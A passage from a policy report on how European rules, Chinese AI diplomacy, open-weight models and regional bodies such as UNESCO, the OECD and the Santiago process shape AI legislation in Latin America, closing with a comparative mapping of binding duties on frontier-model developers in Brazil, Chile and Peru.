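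Once the Medellín firm has paid to comply, it may lobby Colombia to impose the same duties on rivals that sell only there. Siegmann and Anderljung expected countries with significant EU trade to be more likely to copy the Act, because incompatible requirements for high-risk systems would create friction. AI exports matter more here than total trade, since a country that exports mainly copper, coffee or soybeans has few companies with a stake in the Act.

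An exporter might equally prefer weak rules at home, where it could sell a cheaper version. Or it might ask its government only to accept European paperwork, which would spare it a second assessment without burdening its rivals. The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties, which gives exporters less reason to lobby now. In Brazil, businesses have mostly lobbied for lighter duties in the AI bill.

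### EU trade agreements

The EU's main trade agreements in Latin America show little sign of being used to spread its AI rules. Negotiators published the trade text of the agreement with Mercosur, the South American trade bloc that includes Brazil and Argentina, in 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Its provisions on electronic commerce cover matters such as customs duties on electronic transmissions, electronic signatures and unsolicited marketing, and set no rules for AI. Later talks, which ended in December 2024, concentrated on the environment and public procurement, so they are unlikely to have added a binding AI clause.

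The EU's newer trade agreement with Chile has a digital trade chapter that restricts governments' power to demand companies' source code, much as the USMCA does for Mexico. This could limit how deeply a Chilean regulator inspects European software, but it would not oblige Chile to adopt anything like the AI Act.

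## China's influence through technology and diplomacy

China regulated generative AI before the EU's AI Act took effect, yet no Latin American AI bill is known to borrow from Chinese law. China influences the region mainly by offering network equipment, training for officials, seats in new international organisations and AI models that anyone can download. These offers have had little visible effect on the content of AI laws, but the downloadable models make some of those laws harder to enforce.

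### Chinese legal devices and their nearest matches

A bill copied from Chinese law should have some unusual features. China requires companies to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms if their services can sway public opinion or mobilise people. Its labelling rules also require platforms to check files for hidden markers and tell users whether content is confirmed, possible or suspected AI output. A drafter in Bogotá would be unlikely to come up with the public-opinion test or the three content categories independently.

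The closest Latin American provisions differ from the Chinese ones, and most have a likelier source elsewhere.

| Chinese device | Nearest Latin American provision | Likelier source |
|---|---|---|
| Filing of algorithms that can sway public opinion | Colombia's proposed register of high-risk systems | The EU's database of high-risk systems |
| Security assessment before public release | Argentine bill's assessment of every AI system before sale | The AI Act's checks on high-risk systems, extended to all AI |
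| Security assessment before public release | Licences for all AI in Chile's 2023 motion | The deputy's own addition to a European draft |
| Labels on synthetic content | Brazilian electoral court's rules on AI in campaigns | Domestic worries about elections |
| Correction of models that produce illegal content | Mexican bill of December 2024 | Unclear |

The Mexican bill's duty to revise models so that they cannot generate illegal content is the closest match to a Chinese rule. China's 2023 measures require a provider that discovers illegal output to stop it, correct the model (for example by training it further) and report to the authorities. The bill came later, so its drafters could have copied the measures, but a legislator worried about sexual deepfakes could have reached the same idea without reading Chinese law. A matching duty to report to the authorities would be better evidence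 of copying.

Chinese law seems to have had no influence on President Boric's AI bill in Chile, although the science ministry looked at it. The ministry's slides on the bill, *Proyecto de Ley Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), list China's rules on recommendation algorithms as a foreign comparison, beside the AI Act and an American executive order. But the bill they outline requires neither algorithm filings nor security reviews before release. The first seven of its eight principles match, in the same order, the requirements for trustworthy AI that an EU expert group published in 2019. The eighth is consumer protection.

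Researchers also place Brazil's bill closer to Europe's rules than to China's. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), which classifies five sets of AI rules, groups the bill with the EU's and Canada's because all three cover both particular uses of AI and the technology itself. It groups China's rules with those of the United States because both focused on technologies such as generative AI.

Serra, Scafuto and Serra Vieira (2025), in *Regulation of artificial intelligence*, argue that Brazil followed a respected foreign model to gain legitimacy. They describe China's approach as direct state intervention, with technical design that serves political priorities and surveillance. A senator who wants to show that a bill protects rights would gain little by citing that approach, and a drafter who borrowed from it would have the same reason not to say so.

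### Plans and training courses

In May 2025 China and CELAC, a group of 33 Latin American and Caribbean states, adopted an action plan for 2025–2027. Friends of Socialist China's *China and LAC countries bound by a shared commitment to justice* reproduces a machine translation of the plan. In it, China offers to share its experience of AI governance and invite officials to an AI workshop. The plan also covers 5G, cloud computing, joint laboratories and courses on technical standards.

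The Latin American governments committed to very little. In the accompanying declaration, they expressed only a willingness to analyse the plan's possibilities (Presidencia de Colombia, *Declaración de Beijing de la Cuarta Reunión Ministerial del Foro China-Celac*, 2025). Argentina took no part in adopting either the plan or the declaration.

*Plan de Acción 2025–2027*, a summary by Colombia's foreign ministry (Cancillería de Colombia), mentions support for agreed regulatory frameworks on AI. The plan itself refers only to a global framework and standards with broad consensus, not to a shared AI law. According to the ministry, China hopes to invest $8.5 billion in the region over three years. Brasil de Fato (2025) reports about $9.3 billion for purposes ranging from mining to 5G and AI. Neither source gives a separate amount for AI.

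China's foreign ministry set out a broader programme in December 2025, in a policy paper that *For Those who Missed This* (2026) reproduces. The ministry invites governments to join it in carrying out three Chinese initiatives on AI governance and to sign agreements on technical standards. It proposes internet cooperation based on peace, sovereignty, shared governance and benefits for all. It promises aid without political conditions and attaches no condition about AI law, although it treats the position that Taiwan belongs to China as the basis for diplomatic relations.

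*China's Third Policy Paper on Latin America and the Caribbean*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes China's agenda as "largely affirmative". If so, any influence on AI rules should come through learning and imitation, with little coercion. An official from Quito might see during training in Shanghai how the Chinese regulator keeps its register of algorithms, then propose a similar one at home. That influence could take years to appear in a bill, so its absence from bills today is only modest evidence that training has no effect.

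China's offer of AI training to developing countries is small so far. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping promised them 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Divided evenly among about 130 developing countries, that would be fewer than eight places a year for each.

Latin American politicians also had their own ideas about sovereignty before these plans. The Chilean deputy who wrote the 2023 motion said its aim was digital sovereignty, and took most of its content from the EU. References to digital sovereignty in a later bill would therefore be poor evidence of Chinese influence.

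### BRICS and the Shanghai organisation

Brazil has the closest ties to China's AI diplomacy through BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes both countries. China set up a China-BRICS centre for AI development and cooperation in Shanghai in July 2024, Brasil de Fato reports. The centre later helped organise a high-level AI forum in Brazil with four Brazilian ministries and China's industry ministry, according to the programme from BRICS Brasil.

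AI governance was a priority of Brazil's BRICS presidency in 2025. Blanchet's *Artificial Intelligence Governance in BRICS* presents it mainly as a means to development and lower inequality. At their summit in Rio de Janeiro that July, BRICS leaders issued a statement that put the United Nations at the centre of global AI governance and stressed national sovereignty and access to the technology. Brazil had its own reasons to favour these positions, so the statement is better evidence of agreement between Brazil and China than of Chinese influence on Brazil.

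The newest channel is the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* names Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela among them. Dominica, a Caribbean member of CELAC, signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). 曹 and 孙 (2026) report in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* that by November WAICO had 38 founding members and China's foreign ministry was promising practical cooperation and training for developing countries.

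China was the first country to ratify the agreement, in November (Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026)). Brazil's management minister, Esther Dweck, attended the signing ceremony, but Brazil can't ratify the agreement until its Congress approves it.

The China-CELAC declaration places the UN at the centre of AI governance, but WAICO is outside the UN system. WAICO's supporters can answer that it follows the purposes of the UN Charter and that the UN secretary-general attended the signing.

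The organisation's stated goal is to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The RCC, a telecoms body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists three main functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026): harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Neither account mentions requiring developers to test frontier models.

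WAICO could affect safety, most likely through technical standards. If its members agreed on a method for testing whether a model can help build a weapon, a Brazilian regulator could use it instead of writing its own. But the members might agree only on standards for data formats and connections between systems, which would help exporters without addressing models' dangerous abilities.

### Networks and data centres

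Chinese companies have sold telecoms equipment in Latin America for years, and Huawei runs cloud data centres in countries including Brazil, Chile and Mexico. Brazil and China signed a memorandum in May 2025 that covers AI infrastructure, among other subjects, according to Brasil de Fato's *China-Brazil AI agreement reinforces joint researches and infrastructure development* (2025). Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) reports that the two countries' more recent talks also cover cloud computing and semiconductors.

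Technical standards spread through ordinary equipment purchases. A phone company that buys its network from one supplier needs compatible software, spare parts and engineers who know the system. When it expands the network, the same supplier is often the cheapest choice.

Using Chinese equipment does not make AI services in Latin America subject to Chinese AI law. A data centre in Santiago is subject to Chilean law whoever owns it, and China's generative AI measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. A Chinese chatbot built solely for Peruvian hospitals would not need the Chinese security assessment, so Peru would have to decide which checks to require.

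### Open-weight models and enforcement

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download and run it. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers release many of their models this way. Some American and European companies do too, so the enforcement problem would remain even without Chinese models.

Downloaded weights reflect some of the developer's choices. If a developer trains a model to refuse questions that are sensitive in China, or requests for help with cyberattacks, a user in Montevideo gets the same refusals. But someone with modest skill can often remove refusals by training the model a little further, and the download does not include the filters that a developer runs alongside its own online service.

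An extortion gang in Lima might use AI to write threats and imitate relatives' voices. If it uses an online service, the provider has an account, perhaps a payment record, and logs that a court can request. The provider has none of these if the gang runs a downloaded model on its own computer, and may never learn of the crime. Police can still prosecute the gang, but they have to find it by other means.

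| What a regulator wants | Online service | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a user | Ask the provider for its records | Find the computer |
| Stop a dangerous use | Order the provider to add a filter or close the account | Stop the user directly |
| Correct a fault | Have the provider update the model for everyone | Persuade each user to replace the old copy |
| Withdraw the model | Have the provider block access in the country | Remove download links, though existing copies still work |
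| Require tests before release | Threaten the provider's local sales | The developer may have no local sales to lose |

The last row matters most for model-level rules. A developer in Hangzhou that gives away its model weights has no Peruvian revenue to protect and may have no office or representative in Peru. Fining the developer after release would not recall the weights, so testing has to happen beforehand. China's government and the governments of markets the developer depends on are best placed to require it.

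Rules on how AI is used are much easier to enforce for downloaded Chinese models than rules on how it is developed. A bank in Lima that scores borrowers with such a model is still responsible for discrimination, because Peru's rules on credit scoring apply to the bank. The bank may find it easier to show a regulator how the system works, since it holds the weights. But it cannot easily say what data the developer used or which dangerous abilities the developer tested for, unless the developer published that information.

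The largest models are somewhat easier to regulate because they need so much hardware. A model with 600 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 600 gigabytes. Holding it in memory requires at least eight AI chips with 80 gigabytes each, so most people who want to use it will rent computers from a cloud company. A government could require these companies to identify customers and respond to reports of abuse. This would not cover smaller models that run on a laptop, and customers could avoid it by renting computers abroad.

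### Wider choice or new dependence?

Supporters of Chinese technology argue, with good reason, that downloadable Chinese models give governments more choice. A health ministry that can download a capable model does not have to send patients' records to a company in California or accept its prices. Local researchers can adapt the model to Guaraní or Quechua. The government also has an alternative if American companies withdraw their services during a trade dispute with Washington, and no foreign company can switch off a copy that the ministry already has.

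Others worry that this replaces one foreign supplier with another. The ministry may depend on a Chinese developer for the next version, on foreign chips to run it and on the supplier's engineers to maintain the data centre. If the developer stops publishing weights, the ministry will have to keep an ageing model or pay for a newer one. Officials who have trained only on Chinese systems may also write tenders that favour those systems.

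Dependence on foreign technology predates China's influence. Serra and colleagues describe Brazil's AI market as already constrained by this dependence, and warn that copying European rules could worsen it by imposing costs that large foreign firms can bear more easily than local startups.

A Chinese offer creates dependence largely to the extent that switching suppliers later would be difficult. A ministry can replace a downloaded model with an American or European one in weeks if its software allows it. Replacing a national 5G network could take years. Governments can make switching easier by requiring open technical standards in contracts, keeping their data in formats that other systems can read, and training their own engineers. These precautions also make sense with American suppliers.

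## Regional and international bodies

Latin American officials who write AI laws often work with a definition from the OECD, a checklist from UNESCO and advice paid for by a development bank, although no international organisation can enact a law in their countries. European ideas could reach the region through these bodies, which governments could also use to agree on rules of their own.

### Influence without legislation

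International bodies have several tools that give governments a reason to write AI policy. UNESCO, for example, offers a readiness assessment, a long questionnaire on a country's laws, skills, research, economy and infrastructure. Suppose a ministry in Tegucigalpa has three officials to write an AI policy. If one of them has to report that the country has no AI strategy, that official has a reason to propose one before the next assessment.

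| Tool | How it can change a law | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definition | Drafters copy it to save work and match other countries | The OECD's definition of an AI system |
| Readiness assessment | Officials want to fill the gaps they have had to list | UNESCO's questionnaire |
| Ranking | A low place embarrasses a government | The Latin American AI Index |
| Expert mission | Advisers suggest rules they know from elsewhere | Drafting help from UNESCO and the development bank CAF |
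| Model law | Legislators file it with small changes | Texts from the Latin American Parliament |
| Ministerial declaration | Ministers cite it to win support at home | The Santiago Declaration |

Most of these tools work through imitation or learning, since a government can ignore them with few consequences. OECD accession puts more pressure on a government because the candidate country wants membership.

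### The Santiago process

In October 2023, ministers and senior officials from 20 countries met in Santiago with support from UNESCO and CAF, whose shareholders are mostly Latin American and Caribbean governments. In the *Declaración de Santiago* (2023), they agreed to take UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI into account in their policies and to start analysing whether they needed new laws. They also set up a working group, led by Chile, that was supposed to result in an intergovernmental AI council.

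The declaration contains no risk categories, banned uses or deadlines for legislation. On regulation, the ministers asked for the legal analysis to consider human rights principles such as safety, non-discrimination and privacy, and to balance rules that apply in advance against support for innovation.

The declaration's footnotes cite UN resolutions, UNESCO's Recommendation and a statement on AI issued in Montevideo in March 2023 as sources for many of its ideas, but they cite no EU text. The Montevideo statement is the source for a passage saying that the region's people should take part in research and development, not merely supply raw data and low-value annotation. Pomares credits the Santiago Declaration to Khipu, a community of Latin American AI researchers, apparently confusing it with this earlier statement. The declaration is also easy to confuse with the *Declaración de Santiago*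 (2024) of the UN's regional economic commission.

Colombia hosted a separate ministerial meeting in August 2024, which produced the *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024) on AI governance, ecosystems and education. MinTIC's agenda, *Cumbre Ministerial Latinoamericana y del Caribe por la Inteligencia Artificial*, lists speakers from OpenAI, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and UNESCO, so American industry had a chance to address the ministers.

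The Santiago process continued in Montevideo in October 2024. Ministers approved a first roadmap, put Uruguay in charge of the working group and decided to hold a summit every year. UNESCO and CAF offered to act as technical secretariat and provide funding. The *Declaración de Montevideo* (2024) stresses each country's power to set its own policies and does not mention the intergovernmental council.

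The table shows which countries appear in the published lists for the three meetings. The Montevideo column follows the OECD's *AI initiatives from The United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization*, which names 15 countries. Diario Digital's *Soluciones digitales éticas liderarán el encuentro regional* (2024) reports 20, so some of the countries marked "No" may have attended. The Santiago list comes from Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina* (2023).

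| Countries | Santiago 2023 | Cartagena 2024 | Montevideo 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Cuba, Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Honduras, Paraguay, Peru, Uruguay | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Argentina, Costa Rica, Guatemala, Suriname | Yes | Yes | No |
| El Salvador, Jamaica, Mexico | Yes | No | Yes |
| Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Venezuela | Yes | No | No |
| Curaçao, Panama | No | Yes | Yes |
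| Guyana | No | Yes | No |

The *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025* (2024) lists eleven products, most of them due within a year. The two that could affect legislation directly are a map of the region's AI rules and a method for drafting AI regulation and supervising compliance. The others include workshops for government leaders and studies of racism in AI for public security and of demand for supercomputers.

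The ministers planned to meet annually but did not hold the next summit until June 2026, in Santo Domingo. The OECD's *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026) describes a second twelve-month roadmap. The roadmap includes a regional group of specialists on disinformation and AI, a playbook for responding quickly to disinformation, an online course on gender and AI, and a standard for data infrastructure. The Dominican Republic took over the working group for 2026–2027, according to DiarioDigitalRD's *República Dominicana liderará agenda regional de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

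SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026) reports that more than 20 countries agreed to the new declaration. Federico Lecumberry, a machine learning professor in Uruguay, told SciDev.Net that the word "sovereignty" was missing, although ministers in Montevideo had described their roadmap as a way to strengthen the region's digital sovereignty.

These declarations are hard to connect to any particular bill. Brazil's main bill and Chile's first one both predate the Santiago meeting. Chile then led the working group while its own government was writing a bill with European risk tiers. Gisselle Burbano, who heads UNESCO's work on AI ethics in Latin America, told SciDev.Net that the best indicator of success is how many countries turn their commitments into concrete policies. By that standard, the process has led to little legislation so far.

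### UNESCO and CAF

UNESCO has more influence over the Santiago process than its formal powers give it. It wrote the standard that the ministers endorsed, designed the questionnaire used to measure countries against that standard, and helps run the ministers' working group.

Fourteen countries and territories in the region have completed UNESCO's assessment, according to Globethics' *Una gobernanza de la IA justa, soberana e inclusiva* (2026), a position paper by civil society and academic organisations. Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Mexico and Uruguay were among the earlier ones. Eight more, including Peru, Colombia and Cuba, published their reports from April 2025 onwards. The assessment doesn't oblige governments to legislate, and a country can identify gaps in its law without agreeing on how to fill them.

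UNESCO may have had some influence on Peru's 2025 regulation. Peru added bans on unlawful mass surveillance and on lethal autonomous systems in civilian use to the bans it took from Europe. UNESCO's Recommendation opposes using AI for mass surveillance and says that, as a rule, people should not hand over life and death decisions to AI systems. The two texts are similar in substance but not in wording, so the similarity only suggests influence.

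CAF has published a practical guide to designing AI policies, which the ministers in Montevideo recommended. Pomares writes that the Inter-American Development Bank is also becoming more involved. Such help matters most to governments that cannot afford their own specialists, and these governments are also least able to question the advice.

UNESCO's newest regional project, an observatory launched in April 2026 to support public policy, focuses more narrowly on AI in education, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches regional observatory on AI in education in Latin America* (2026).

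### ECLAC's index and digital agenda

ECLAC, the UN's economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean, works with CENIA, Chile's national AI centre, on the Latin American AI Index. The 2025 edition used more than a hundred indicators to sort nineteen countries into pioneers, adopters and explorers. According to Globethics, the index found that the region receives only 1.12% of global AI investment and that its weak presence in standards bodies reduces its influence on global rules.

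CENIA's index also measures governance, so a government can improve its score by adopting a strategy or a law. But a government that dislikes its place can cite another ranking. CENIA's 2024 index put Chile, Brazil and Uruguay in the top group and Argentina in the second. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American research group, gave Argentina 9 points in its 2026 index, against 8 for Brazil and Chile. The two results are compatible because the second index measures democratic values, but they give governments different incentives.

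ECLAC's advice concerns development more than safety. In October 2026, ECLAC and CENIA urged the region to make AI its own and use it to tackle the structural problems that limit development, according to ABC Color's *Cepal dice que la región debe "avanzar en apropiación" de la IA* (2026).

In early December, 24 countries meeting in São Paulo approved ECLAC's new digital agenda, eLAC2028, and Brazil took the chair (La Estrella de Panamá's *América Latina pacta su hoja de ruta hacia la soberanía digital* (2026)). The agenda's regional priority is digital sovereignty, according to TeleSemana's *América Latina adopta la agenda eLAC2028 con la soberanía digital como prioridad* (2026). 24 Horas' *América Latina busca estrechar colaboración para dar impulso a la IA* (2026) describes the conference's aim as capturing some of the value AI generates instead of just using the technology.

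### The OAS, the Latin American Parliament and Mercosur

The Organization of American States (OAS) has probably influenced AI legislation most through the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which its members adopted in 2013. Brazil's AI bill takes its definitions of discrimination from the convention. The OAS also works on digital government, and its officials joined Inter-American Development Bank officials at a ministerial meeting on the subject (Acento's *República Dominicana impulsa una nueva etapa de transformación digital* (2026)). More than 20 countries agreed there to work on digital identities that are valid across borders and on government systems that can exchange data (Acento's *Más de 20 países acuerdan impulsar la transformación digital desde Santo Domingo* (2026)).

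The Latin American Parliament, or Parlatino, consists of delegates from national legislatures. It writes model laws, which those legislatures can adopt, change or ignore. Its 2023 model law on "neurorights", which protect people's brain activity and the data drawn from it, followed a Chilean constitutional amendment of 2021 and turned one country's idea into a template for the others. A model law on AI could spread in the same way, which would make it harder to tell whether one country had copied another. If bills in Panama and Bolivia shared a clause, for example, both might have taken it from Parlatino.

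Mercosur can adopt binding rules, but its members decide by consensus and usually have to write each rule into national law before it takes effect. They would struggle to agree on AI. In November 2026, ministers from Latin America, Spain and Portugal agreed in Madrid to create an Ibero-American AI alliance to promote responsible and safe AI and strengthen digital sovereignty. Argentina and Paraguay, two of Mercosur's four founders, dissociated themselves from it, according to Diario Libre's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026). Although the alliance could go ahead without them, Mercosur would need their agreement to adopt a rule on AI.

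The alliance's text was to go to the region's heads of state for adoption (Europa Press' *Los países iberoamericanos acuerdan en Madrid la Alianza Iberoamericana de IA* (2026)). Spain's participation could help European rules spread to Latin America, as the Ibero-American Data Protection Network did for privacy law.

### OECD membership and accession

Mexico, Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica belong to the OECD, which opened accession discussions with Argentina, Brazil and Peru in January 2022. Governments value membership partly because it signals to investors that a country is well run.

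A country applying to join the OECD has to state its position on each of the organisation's legal instruments, including the Recommendation on AI. Committees of member states compare its laws and practice with those instruments and may ask for changes. The members must then agree unanimously to admit it. The OECD can therefore offer membership as a reward, somewhat as the EU does with its adequacy decisions on data protection, so accession is a mild form of coercion in the broad sense.

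On AI, though, the OECD asks for little that would burden a government. Its Recommendation is non-binding and sets out principles such as transparency, robustness and accountability, without risk tiers or fines. A candidate for membership could satisfy it with a national strategy and a light law, so accession gives Brazil no particular reason to pass the Senate's version of its AI bill.

The timing also suggests that accession is only part of the explanation. Argentina, Brazil and Peru endorsed the AI principles in 2019, before formal accession discussions began, though Argentina and Brazil had already applied to join. Peru used the OECD's definition of an AI system in its 2023 law, a year after receiving its accession roadmap. It may have wanted to please the reviewers, but Chile, a member since 2010, chose the same definition. Drafters have good reason to copy a short definition that many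 countries already use, whether or not their country wants to join the OECD.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation behind the data protection treaty Convention 108, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join it. Schwab and colleagues note that five of the eleven non-member states that negotiated it were Latin American, while none was African. The five were Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay. Brazil and Chile, which have the region's most closely watched AI bills, were not among them.

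Uruguay signed the convention in 2025, the first of the five to do so. Signing shows support, but a country takes on the treaty's duties only when it ratifies. Globethics was still urging governments to ratify in July 2026.

A country that joins the Council of Europe's AI convention must ensure that its public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Suppose Uruguay ratifies the convention and a welfare office uses software to decide who receives benefits. The government would have to assess the system's risks and give rejected applicants a way to complain and enough information to challenge the decision. It would also have to consider whether any uses of AI are bad enough to ban, but it could decide for itself which, if any, to prohibit.

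The duties are looser for private companies, because a government can either apply the convention's rules to them directly or address the risks through other measures. The convention does not cover national defence.

The convention would add little regulation of frontier models. It generally exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights. A developer's pre-release checks for dangerous abilities mostly fall under this exemption, so the convention would not require them.

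The treaty could still have more legal force than anything else these bodies have produced. In Argentina and Costa Rica, for example, a ratified treaty ranks above ordinary statutes, so a court could rely on it even if the legislature never passed an AI law.

### European ideas and regional ones

European risk tiers reached Latin American bills mostly without help from these bodies. The Santiago Declaration, UNESCO's Recommendation and the OECD's principles don't contain such tiers. Drafters in Brazil, Chile and Peru could take them directly from the EU's text, which was available in Spanish and Portuguese. Advisers from UNESCO or CAF may have recommended the European approach in private, but the wording and order of the bills' lists suggest direct copying.

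These bodies have themselves contributed mostly shared principles and definitions. Some of these reflect European thinking, but UNESCO's 193 member states adopted its Recommendation together, and the OECD's definition of AI influenced the EU's. The Council of Europe's convention would be the clearest case of a European text reaching Latin America through an international body.

The Ibero-American Data Protection Network gave governments a finished set of standards in Spanish that they could turn into a statute. The Santiago process has so far given them studies, courses and a method for writing their own proposals, so drafters who are short of time have a reason to use the EU's text instead.

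A regional body can write its own risk categories even if it has no power to legislate. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe the African Union's 2024 AI strategy, which covers environmental risks, including electronic waste and data centres' demands on water supplies, as well as system-level risks, structural risks and risks to African values. The strategy is non-binding, but a ministry in Accra could use it as a starting point for an alternative to the EU's risk tiers.

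Latin American governments have a basis for something similar. They have repeatedly prioritized disinformation, inequality, the environment and digital sovereignty, which the AI Act's risk tiers cover much less. Pomares argues that the region should concentrate on adopting AI, and that Europe's framework cannot work without institutions like Europe's. Pomares still considers regional coordination the only likely way to gain a voice in global AI governance, but cites Mercosur's crisis as a sign of how difficult coordination is.

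### Joint work on frontier models

The Santiago process has produced no joint programme for evaluating frontier models or reporting incidents involving them. The first roadmap includes neither, and the OECD lists neither among the outputs of the second. The planned disinformation playbook comes closest. It could help an electoral authority respond to a fake video of a candidate, but it would not help anyone test whether a model can assist a cyberattack.

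The OECD runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards that any government can consult. Schwab and colleagues report that its figures have risen sharply since January 2025. The monitor relies on news coverage, so it misses incidents that a developer keeps to itself. The main forum for evaluation is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together governments' testing bodies. Its founding members included Kenya but no Latin American country.

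Globethics' paper contains more specific proposals for frontier developers, though they mostly concern fairness. The organisations want developers to report how well their models handle different languages and to help pay for preserving Indigenous ones. They also want funding for independent audits and a regional observatory to measure AI's performance in each language. The observatory could also do some safety work, since staff who test a model's Quechua or Guaraní could check whether it refuses dangerous requests in those languages as reliably as in English.

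## Duties on frontier models in Latin American texts

No AI law in force in Brazil, Peru or El Salvador requires developers to test frontier models for dangerous abilities, and Chile has no AI law yet. Brazil's AI bill would create duties for developers of general-purpose AI, but it describes the danger as harm to people's rights. Chile's bill would regulate almost all AI according to how it is used.

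The most systematic evidence comes from the August 2026 mapping by Schwab and colleagues, whose twenty jurisdictions include Brazil, Chile and Peru.

### How the mapping counted rules

Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators. They coded only original legal texts, not summaries or news reports. They use "instrument" for laws, bills, guidelines and national strategies.

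An instrument counted if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI, or if its provisions responded to risks specific to general-purpose AI. Provisions on loss of control, or on AI that helps people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, always qualified. The researchers left out rules on defence and any law on AI in general that met neither test.

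They then extracted the relevant provisions, usually one record per section of a text, and sorted them into four areas:

- **Systemic risk assessment** covers duties to assess risks that could seriously harm a whole sector or society.
- **Evaluation and verification** covers duties to measure what a model or system does, or to check claims about it.
- **Prohibitions and monitoring** covers bans on uses, capabilities or results, and any means of detecting breaches.
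- **Serious incident reporting** covers duties to notify someone after harm such as a death, a breakdown of critical infrastructure or a serious violation of rights.

The researchers coded a text's legal status separately from its wording, so a guideline that says companies "must" test a model does not count as binding. When a complete search found nothing in an area, they recorded a "confirmed absence". Outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction.

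### Few binding rules, and very few for developers

The mapping contains 382 provisions from 101 instruments. Only 85 of the provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none.

Binding rules are rarest in the areas where they would matter most for frontier models. Sixteen jurisdictions have a total of 136 provisions on evaluation, of which only six are binding. Ninety provide for self-assessment, and most name a kind of test but don't define a failing result. Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 target a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful result. None specifies how capable a model must be for the ban to apply. Of the 27 provisions on incident reporting, only three set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it.

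Schwab and colleagues state in the paper's abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU binds model developers to evaluate their models, but in the chapter on evaluation they list both Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 Framework Act as imposing binding evaluation duties on the company that built the model. They also describe Korea as the only jurisdiction to have legislated, "of its own accord", binding rules that run from a definition and a computing threshold to assessment and evaluation.

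The two statements may reflect different ways of counting. Korea's risk-management and assessment duties fall on "AI business operators", which include companies that deploy AI as well as those that develop it. Korea's class of high-performance models is also narrower than Europe's. To qualify, a model must have taken at least 10^26 operations to train, be state of the art and meet a severity test. A model between the EU's threshold and Korea's would be classed as carrying systemic risk under EU law but fall outside the Korean class.

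Still, the chapter is more specific than the abstract and cites the article. If it is right, South Korea has shown that a country without a frontier developer can pass laws governing the companies that build models. That would not show whether Brazil or Chile could enforce such a law as well as South Korea could.

### Brazil, Chile and Peru

| Area | Brazil | Chile | Peru |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of general-purpose AI or a type of it | Yes, including one in binding rules | In the bill only | None |
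| Systemic risk assessment | Binding, but not on model developers | In the bill only | None |
| Evaluation | Binding for courts | In the bill only | None |
| Prohibitions | Binding | In the bill only | Binding |
| Serious incident reporting | Binding for courts | None | None |
| Binding evaluation duty on model developers | None | None | None |

Brazil has the second-largest body of binding rules in the sample, but none of it requires developers to evaluate their models. The rules come from three instruments on the courts, elections and crime.

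Resolution 615, which the National Council of Justice (CNJ) issued in 2025, governs the courts' own use of AI. It is the only single-sector instrument in the sample that covers all four areas. Impact assessments of court AI must be audited. Courts must report adverse events involving generative AI within 72 hours, and may have to take corrective action if they do not. Outside EU law, no other reporting duty in the mapping has both a deadline and a consequence.

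Suppose a court in Recife uses a commercial model to summarise case files, and the tool reveals the name of a protected witness. If this counts as an adverse event, the court must report it to another part of the Brazilian state. The resolution does not require the developer to report the fault or to check whether courts elsewhere have had the same problem. Brazilian officials could learn a good deal from these reports about how models fail in practice, but only in court work.

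Resolution 23.755, which the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) issued in 2026, covers synthetic campaign material. If a campaign circulates a fake video of an opponent, the rule applies to whoever distributes the video but not to the company whose model generated it.

The mapping treats CNJ Resolution 615 as binding in its analysis but labels it "soft law" in its list of sources. "Binding" makes more sense, since the council governs the courts. The choice barely changes the overall result. All ten court provisions in the dataset are Brazilian, and removing them from the binding total would lower the binding share from 22% to about 20%.

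Chile's coverage comes from one bill that has not passed. Schwab and colleagues count four mandatory evaluation provisions in it, which apply to both providers and companies that deploy AI. Two Chilean experts told the researchers they did not expect the bill to go further in its present form. A Senate committee has since approved it in general, but the government still wants to replace the text.

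One of the Chilean experts also described a non-binding rule that worked. The national consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI. It would be harder to get developers to test for dangerous abilities this way, since customers can't see whether the tests have been run.

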